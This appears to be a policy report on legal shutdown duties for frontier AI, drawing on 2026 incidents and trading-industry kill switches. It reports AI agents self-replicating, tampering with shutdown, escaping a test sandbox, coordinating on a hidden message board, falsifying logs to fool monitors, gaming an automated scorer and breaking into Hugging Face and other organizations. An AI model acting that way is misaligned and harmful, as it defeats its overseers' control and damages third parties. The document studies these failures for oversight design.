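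Research in 2026 has extended to models that protect other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings in which models inflated another model's scores, tampered with shutdown mechanisms or moved another model's weights, often without any explicit incentive. This matters if a developer uses one model to monitor another and raise the alarm, because the monitoring model might not do so. At least one alarm should therefore work without a model's judgment, such as an automatic limit on spending or network traffic. It is too early to attribute loyalty or fear to these systems. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), an experiment on a very small model, cautions that a preference for staying on does not demonstrate a motive to survive.

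Even a shutdown that reached every copy of an agent would not undo what the agent had already done. According to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026), one of Anthropic's models uploaded malware during a test, and the malware ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Shutting down the model would not have removed the malware, which didn't need the model to run. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which would also leave less to clean up after a shutdown.

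### With a host the developer can instruct

When a cloud provider or licensed partner runs the model, a shutdown may depend on how quickly and completely the host acts. The developer can instruct the host to stop, but a large service runs many copies at once and often has software that automatically replaces any that fail. If the host's engineers stop the copies without turning off that software, new ones may start within minutes.

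An agent might have permission to start new copies of a model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, includes a test scenario in which an agent's job is to keep enough copies of a model running to meet demand. In another scenario, an automatic process periodically shuts down services to free up resources, and the researchers look for signs that the agent copies itself in response. To stop an agent whose job is to keep copies running, the host would have to withdraw the agent's permission to start new ones before shutting down the existing ones.

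A shutdown duty gives the developer a reason to agree on these steps with the host in advance and put them in the contract. But neither SB 1047, whose duty covers only copies "controlled by a developer", nor H.R. 9917 would require the two companies to rehearse together. A developer could therefore comply and still discover during an emergency that the host needs half a day to find every copy.

### Stolen and escaped weights

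If a thief copies a model's weights to another computer, shutting down the original does not stop the copy. An AI agent could in principle also copy its own weights, which researchers call self-replication. They distinguish a model's ability to self-replicate from its tendency to try.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies on new machines and keep access to those machines.

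AISI tests the component skills separately in a sandbox, using simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible, so these scores don't mean that a model could escape 60 percent of the time. A real escape would require a model to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing, and the December report described models as "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI's blog had listed no newer self-replication scores by late October 2026.

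In May 2026, Palisade tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent had to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent refused.

| Agent | Released | Model it had to copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
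| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | Itself | 33% |

In a separate test, the researchers gave the smaller Qwen model one prompt on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, with each new copy attacking the next target. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes. H.R. 9917 would give a developer 15 days to report an incident.

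The targets were deliberately easy, each with a single known type of weakness and no further defenses, and the agents had instructions to replicate. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. At one gigabit per second, that transfer would take about 13 minutes, so someone would have to be watching the network to catch it. Transfers of smaller models are harder to spot. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and engineers can compress it further.

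Copies can spread even if few of their attacks succeed. Suppose 6 percent succeed, as in the third round of one of Palisade's tests, and each copy attacks 20 equally weak computers before someone removes it. Each copy then makes 1.2 new ones on average, so the number grows. If defenders remove each copy after ten attacks, it makes only 0.6 on average, and the copies eventually die out. Most real computers are better defended than Palisade's, but the calculation shows why the speed of removal matters.

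There is less evidence that models try to replicate on their own. AISI had no evidence of spontaneous attempts as of December 2025. Air and colleagues cite earlier studies that provoked attempts. In one, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that a new model would replace them.

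Anthropic's more recent experiments concern household devices. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story published in Deccan Chronicle on October 13, reports that Anthropic thinks small models may be months away from being able to spread through products such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In simplified tests that left out some security steps, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. If Anthropic is right, a model could eventually run on machines that no cloud provider can switch off.

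Another problem for a shutdown law is that a closed model can set up a different AI system that keeps running after the closed model is shut down. The Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's table couldn't copy their own weights, which stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Anthropic could have stopped Claude at any moment, but the Qwen copies Claude had already set up would have kept running.

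A shutdown by the developer is still useful after a system escapes, because it stops the original from making more copies, and the developer may be able to use its logs to find where the existing ones went. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after an escape, before the system has spread widely or built up backups. The system then still depends on a few identifiable machines, so quick action by the developer and one or two cloud providers might end the incident.

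### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can shut down its own hosted version and remove the download link, but it can't stop the copies people already have. AISI finds that people can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring that comes with it, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses after release. Losing the refusals can matter a great deal, since the larger Qwen model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs in Palisade's tests.

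How much this gap in a shutdown duty matters depends on how capable open models are. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same hacking ability as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

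Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January and shuts it down in March because it is too good at breaking into computers. At the current pace, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability between May and August, so the shutdown would have kept that ability out of general circulation for two to five months. This estimate covers only hacking, and the lag between closed and downloadable models may be different for biology or persuasion.

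A few months can still be valuable. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about a dangerous capability and when attackers can easily use it. Software companies could use such a buffer to fix the flaws the closed model had found. The delay is much less useful against a threat that takes years to prepare for, such as a new pathogen.

Developers of open models can best prevent harm before publication, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for open models that work with proteins, but warned that further training might undo it. A shutdown duty doesn't require such precautions. Extending the duty to downloaded copies would in practice ban the publication of open models, and lawmakers who want that should debate it openly.

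### When the developer's switch fails

Others can act when the developer can't, but their measures affect more bystanders. A website that distributes the weights can take them down with little disruption, which prevents new downloads. A cloud provider can disconnect an account, along with everything else the customer runs on it. A network operator can block traffic to a few known addresses with fairly little disruption. If the copies keep moving, it may have to disconnect a whole section of the network, including homes and businesses that have nothing to do with the attack.

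Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. Shutting down each one would generally cause more collateral damage than shutting down the one before it. A system might survive in one region with only some of the five, so cutting the network between two countries could leave a working copy in each. Officials would also need access to the infrastructure, which they may not have if the copies are on consumers' devices.

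More extreme proposals come from Vermeer, a RAND researcher whose work Gruetzemacher discusses. One is to shut down the global internet, which Vermeer considers particularly difficult. Another is to release a "hunter/killer" AI that tracks down the rogue system and deletes it, or a "digital vermin" program that spreads quickly and uses up the computing power the rogue system needs. The hunter/killer AI would probably have to be as free of restrictions as its target, so officials would be releasing a second uncontrolled system. The last resort is an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which would disable electronics over a huge area, including equipment that hospitals and water systems depend on.

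Even these measures might leave dormant copies behind. Replacing the affected network and computing equipment would remove nearly all doubt, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival. Gruetzemacher puts more hope in preparation. If a country has backup power and reserves of food and medicine, officials can disconnect infrastructure with less harm to the public, and so may be more willing to do it in time.

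The experiments don't suggest that a government needs the extreme options now. The copies in Palisade's tests ran on powerful rented machines, where a cloud provider could have stopped them by disconnecting an account. Lawmakers would get more from giving cloud and network operators clear legal authority to isolate a runaway system than from planning a global internet shutdown. They would have to revise this approach if small models learned to spread through household devices, because the operators isolating them would then be internet providers with millions of ordinary customers.

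### How well a shutdown duty covers each case

| Where the system runs | Coverage | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | Good, if the agent can't reach the switch | Remove malware, reset passwords and reverse transactions |
| A host the developer can instruct | Partial; depends on the contract and the host's speed | The host must find every copy and prevent restarts |
| Stolen or escaped weights | Poor; stops the original but none of the copies | Cloud and network operators must find and isolate the copies |
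| Published weights | None, apart from the developer's own service | Whoever runs each copy, or their cloud provider, must stop it |

Coverage is best for the newest closed models, which are usually the most capable. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face belongs in the top row because OpenAI was running the agents itself. An attack on the same company by someone using a downloaded model would belong in the bottom row. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they could match the hacking ability of July's closed models by February 2027.

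## Who noticed and who acted in the incidents of 2026

A developer can't use its off switch until somebody notices a problem and decides that it is serious. People who favor relying on developers expect them to do both faster than an agency could. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and by Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers, and in June a government order led Anthropic to take two models offline.

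### What OpenAI saw before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The company's August 26 technical report shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

In May, according to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. On May 26 some agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not describe anyone stopping a run in response.

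On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

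The agents overloaded the server, which failed late on July 4. Responders investigating the failure on July 5 found that someone had administrator control, so they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by July 6. OpenAI says its leaders for incident detection and response did not yet realize that the agents had a message board, even though the staff who handled the June alert had found it. Security tests resumed on July 7, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

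OpenAI had therefore stopped its agents once before the breach, and the stop worked. Its mistake was to restart them after closing only the route they had used, because the same server had other flaws and the agents still had a reason to look for them. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

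### July 11 to July 20

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrative access to several groups of machines. By Monday they had downloaded four private code repositories. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

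OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of the new agents joined in. If anyone had been watching, OpenAI could have kept the attack smaller by not starting more agents.

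Nobody at OpenAI ended the attack. By the morning of July 12, many of the runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer, which seems to have been the attack's main purpose.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to find suspicious patterns in security data. It fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it. It also promised that a serious alert would now page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its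 response over the weekend had been slower than it wanted.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with other developers' commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would normally have taken days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its program for vetted defenders. A lead responder could help by arranging access to suitable models for potential victims before an attack.

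On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that the attacker belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's server, and OpenAI had records of agents misusing that server. Someone who had seen both might have made the connection that day, although the name may not have clearly identified OpenAI as the server's owner.

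OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. At 14:43 they read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day they had blocked new runs.

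OpenAI's responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on July 20, when they found some of its credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and it replied that it had already cancelled two after the break-in. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favorite detail of the story. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

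In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily lead a reader to think that OpenAI had discovered the Hugging Face breach on its own. But according to its later technical report, the team detected agents attacking OpenAI's systems six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and learned what they had done to Hugging Face by calling the company.

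### Containment, cloud providers and the government

OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the models than to stop the test. By July 23, its staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of internal research models behind most of the attack. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference connected with the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, it shut down another version from the family after discovering that it was still in use. All of this happened on systems that OpenAI controlled, where a shutdown should be easiest.

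Cloud providers played little part in the response, and neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report credits one with noticing or stopping the attack. The agents had used a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet, and from there they worked their way further into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this, and the company says its platform was not compromised. OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and it notified the services' owners afterward.

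The government also has almost no role in the two companies' accounts. Hugging Face told law enforcement, but neither company describes an official helping to trace the attack or ordering anyone to stop. Supporters of relying on firms can fairly point out that the victim contained the intrusion and the developer traced it without help. Opponents can answer that the developer took nine days to learn of the attack its agents had begun on July 11, and did so partly by luck.

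Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, read unredacted transcripts and took no payment, but they were not asked to judge how OpenAI had responded, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from what they published. The two reports differ slightly on a point that affects monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, because agents had learned to disguise which command they had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors see. According to both reports, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

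### Break-ins discovered weeks or months later

In late July, OpenAI said it was still finding a few cases in which its models had used exposed passwords on other services, but nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI discovered a more sensitive case, in which its agents had gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on June 18. The Australian government learned of the access on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

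OpenAI didn't know for at least six of those weeks, which was a monitoring problem. After the discovery, it took somewhere between ten and forty days to tell Australia, the victim, and that delay was a choice. An American reporting law would not necessarily have shortened the second delay. H.R. 9917, for example, doesn't require anyone to inform a foreign government.

A shutdown in August could have kept the same agents from gaining access again, but it couldn't undo the access in June. By August, the Australian government needed a record of what the agents had seen or changed. OpenAI was best placed to provide one, if it had kept the logs.

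Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. Its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests that it had configured wrongly. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests dated back to April, three to four months before the disclosure, and the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 was the model whose malware ran on 15 systems.

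The tests at both companies were supposed to keep agents away from real targets. This probably made the break-ins harder to notice, since staff who see an agent attacking something in a hacking test have good reason to think it is doing what the test requires. The owner of the real target sees an ordinary break-in and has no particular reason to suspect an AI developer. A developer could detect such break-ins more easily by checking the addresses its agents contact against a list of the test's machines, and could stop any run that contacts something else.

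### Work the companies stopped themselves

Both developers later stopped some of their work, though no law required it. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28.

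The incident of September 20 is a better test of whether OpenAI had learned to act early. An agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By September 25 the company had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

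Press accounts disagree about what prompted the wider pause. The Press Trust of India, relying on OpenAI's report, traced it to the September 20 incident. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed U.S. government websites during the summer. Both could have contributed. Reuters later relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

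In June, OpenAI's staff found agents controlling a server and exchanging messages, and let the run continue. In September, the company stopped a run over what seems to be a smaller violation. Its managers had evidently become much more cautious, but only after a public scandal. A legal duty to follow written stopping conditions, like the one in SB 1047, might have made them cautious sooner if OpenAI had written a condition that covered what its staff found in June.

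Anthropic also reported cutbacks, a month after disclosing the three break-ins. In its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external security evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

These pauses count in favor of relying on developers, because each one delayed valuable work and no official had ordered it. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would switch off a product that customers already depend on. Delaying a model's training or release slows the developer down, but it doesn't break a bank's software or a hospital's appointment system.

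### The export order against Anthropic

A government order took a model offline in only one of these cases, and that case did not involve an agent escaping control. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricting access to both.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the fullest public account of the legal basis. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a particular company that it needs a license for specified exports. He relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations allow a license requirement where there is an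 unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use the product.

The requirement covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call the last a "deemed export". If a Canadian engineer opened Mythos 5 at Anthropic's San Francisco office, that could count as an export. The requirement would last until the bureau replaced or withdrew it, and Anthropic could face civil or criminal penalties for ignoring it.

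Anthropic's staff switched off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because they had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown for everyone, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Americans could legally have kept using the two models. The company's other models stayed available.

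How long the company had to comply is less certain. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic's own announcements describe an order that took effect at once and mention no grace period, so the safer conclusion is that the company had hours at most.

The reason for the order is also in dispute. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of this. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick cited the danger that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern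 could obtain the models.

Those accounts are compatible. The regulation requires a risk of military-intelligence use, so Lutnick had to cite one even if the Amazon researchers' claims prompted him to act, as Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* reports. The public documents do not show whether the flaw was as minor as Anthropic said.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, confirmed at a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). H.R. 9917 would require some consultation.

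Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's foreign employees lost access along with its customers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. He first allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, in a letter reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to "proactively detect and address security risks" associated with them.

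The controls lasted 18 days, but most users waited a little longer to regain access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services got it back later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. This is probably why some reports describe a three-week suspension.

An export order controls who may use a model but does not shut it down. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI a similar letter on July 11, it would have kept foreign staff away from the models that were attacking Hugging Face, but American staff could have continued the test. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on July 1 that Washington had already asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A version of that model took part in the July attack from inside OpenAI, where a limit on customers had no effect.

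### Whether a missing switch was to blame

| Case | Who noticed or reported it | Delay before the developer knew | What stopped it | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Nine days from the first theft of data | Many runs ended by themselves; Hugging Face removed the intruders | Received a report from the victim |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Alert the same day; five and a half hours more before staff began stopping runs | OpenAI ended the test | None in OpenAI's account |
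| Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, in August | Six to ten weeks | No shutdown at the time; OpenAI found the access afterward | Australia learned on September 10 |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Anthropic, disclosed July 30 | Up to three or four months from the earliest test to disclosure | In one case, removal of the malicious software | No shutdown order |
| OpenAI training run, September 20 | OpenAI | Under a week | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other work | No shutdown order |
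| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Reportedly Amazon researchers | Not an escape; the seriousness of the flaw is disputed | Anthropic switched off access for everyone | Commerce required a license for foreign access |

A developer's lack of any means to stop its model was not the main reason harm continued in any of these cases. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in June but decided not to. It could also have stopped them on July 11 if it had known what they were doing. Anthropic lacked a finer control in June.

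A duty to maintain shutdown controls would still have helped OpenAI somewhat. OpenAI said in August that it was developing tools to find and halt tests company-wide by type of work, agent or task, which implies that it didn't yet have them. With such tools, it might have begun stopping runs sooner on July 19 and found the overlooked version of its model before July 29. But a company could have all four shutdown abilities that H.R. 9917 would require and still make the mistake OpenAI's on-call staff made in June.

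OpenAI has expanded its use of AI to read models' written reasoning and flag worrying behavior. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and expects them to pause the work if they can't conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Had this rule applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored passwords. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to the notification.

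OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but a company testing its monitor on an attack it has already studied knows what to look for. The alert would also have made no difference if the staff had again decided to let the test continue. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and read complete transcripts. They could then ask why the on-call staff let the June run continue, which OpenAI's published account does not explain.

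## What mandatory stop controls did in trading and oil drilling

People who would rely on private firms and people who want a public lead responder also disagree about whether officials would still have a role if developers had to keep an off switch. No American law has yet required frontier developers to keep one, so there is no record to examine in AI, but there is one in automated trading and offshore drilling. In both industries, the law already required a safety control before a famous accident, and the government also had powers of its own. The official documents about those accidents don't discuss runaway AI models, so any lesson for AI has to be inferred.

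### Limits and kill functions in automated trading

A stock exchange takes orders only from its members, most of which are brokers. By 2010 many brokers let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's identifier, and some didn't check those orders at all. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ended this "naked" access with Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

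Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker must set credit or capital limits in advance and have controls that reject any order that would exceed them or that looks mistaken or duplicated. The broker has to keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", review its controls every year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but its limits should block orders automatically.

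The European Union also requires a switch that a person can operate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) says that an investment firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. Compliance staff must have direct access to the function or be able to reach someone who does at any time. Canceling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, just as shutting down an AI system doesn't undo what it has already done.

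The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to match every outside connection to the agent that made it, which would have helped OpenAI in July. The firm must test its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, once a year at twice the heaviest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. H.R. 9917 requires an audit after an order, but no test of a shutdown capability before an emergency.

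### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and kept buying and selling without detecting that the orders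 were already filled.

Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors got worse or better prices than they should have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

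Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's 9:30 opening, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that referred to the order software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

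Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the system before investigating. The SEC concluded that the firm needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a malfunctioning system.

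### Why the rule already in force did not help

Brokers had been required to comply with most of the Market Access Rule since July 2011, more than a year before the accident. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. But the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certification in March 2012 that stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, this wording was a drafting error that he didn't notice.

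Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it closed the route its agents had used to reach the internet and restarted the tests two days later.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced fourteen months after the accident as the first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost the company. Knight bore most of the damage itself and still hadn't told its staff when to shut the system down, which counts against the argument, made by supporters of relying on developers, that a firm with a lot to lose will take care. Its managers seem not to have imagined the risk, and probably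 didn't ignore it out of greed. A larger fine does little to help managers foresee a risk, but an outside tester who asked them to stop the order software during a simulated malfunction might have made them consider it.

One major failure doesn't prove that the rule is useless, because its successes are much harder to count. When a limit blocks a mistaken order, newspapers have nothing to report. Later reviews suggest real but incomplete progress. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, helped review firms' controls after Nordic share prices suddenly crashed in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built automatic checks into their trading, but that their setup and management of those checks was "not always robust". In the United States, *Market Access Rule*,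 guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, still lists unreasonable capital limits and too much trust in vendors' controls among the problems.

ESMA's advice to trading firms would suit AI developers equally well. It says that traders shouldn't be able to override the strictest limits, and that firms should consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. It also says that a firm using another company's trading software should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. An AI developer whose model runs on a partner's servers has the same problem, and neither H.R. 9917 nor SB 1047 expressly required a contract letting the developer shut the model down without the partner's consent.

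### Exchanges and regulators behind the firm's switch

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to be able to suspend a member firm's access on its own initiative or at the regulator's request. The exchange must also have its own kill function for use if a member is technically unable to cancel its orders, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. A regulator can therefore stop a firm that can't or won't stop itself. H.R. 9917 gives the Secretary no such power over cloud providers that only rent out machines.

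In the United States, SEC chair Mary Jo White asked exchanges in September 2013 to adopt kill switches that could stop trading when technology failed. Her request followed an interruption in the trading of Nasdaq-listed shares. Markets Media's *Kill Switches Stir Controversy* (2013) suggested that this might treat the symptoms rather than the cause. That is true of any emergency stop, and it's a good reason to fix the cause as well.

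American exchanges first adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987, under rules the SEC approves. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all the exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 percent, though neither of these halts applies late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Exchanges used the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020. The SEC can also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, unless the president objects. EU law requires regulated markets to be able to halt or constrain trading after a sharp price move, according to A&O Shearman's *European Securities and Markets Authority Updates its Procedure and Template* (2017).

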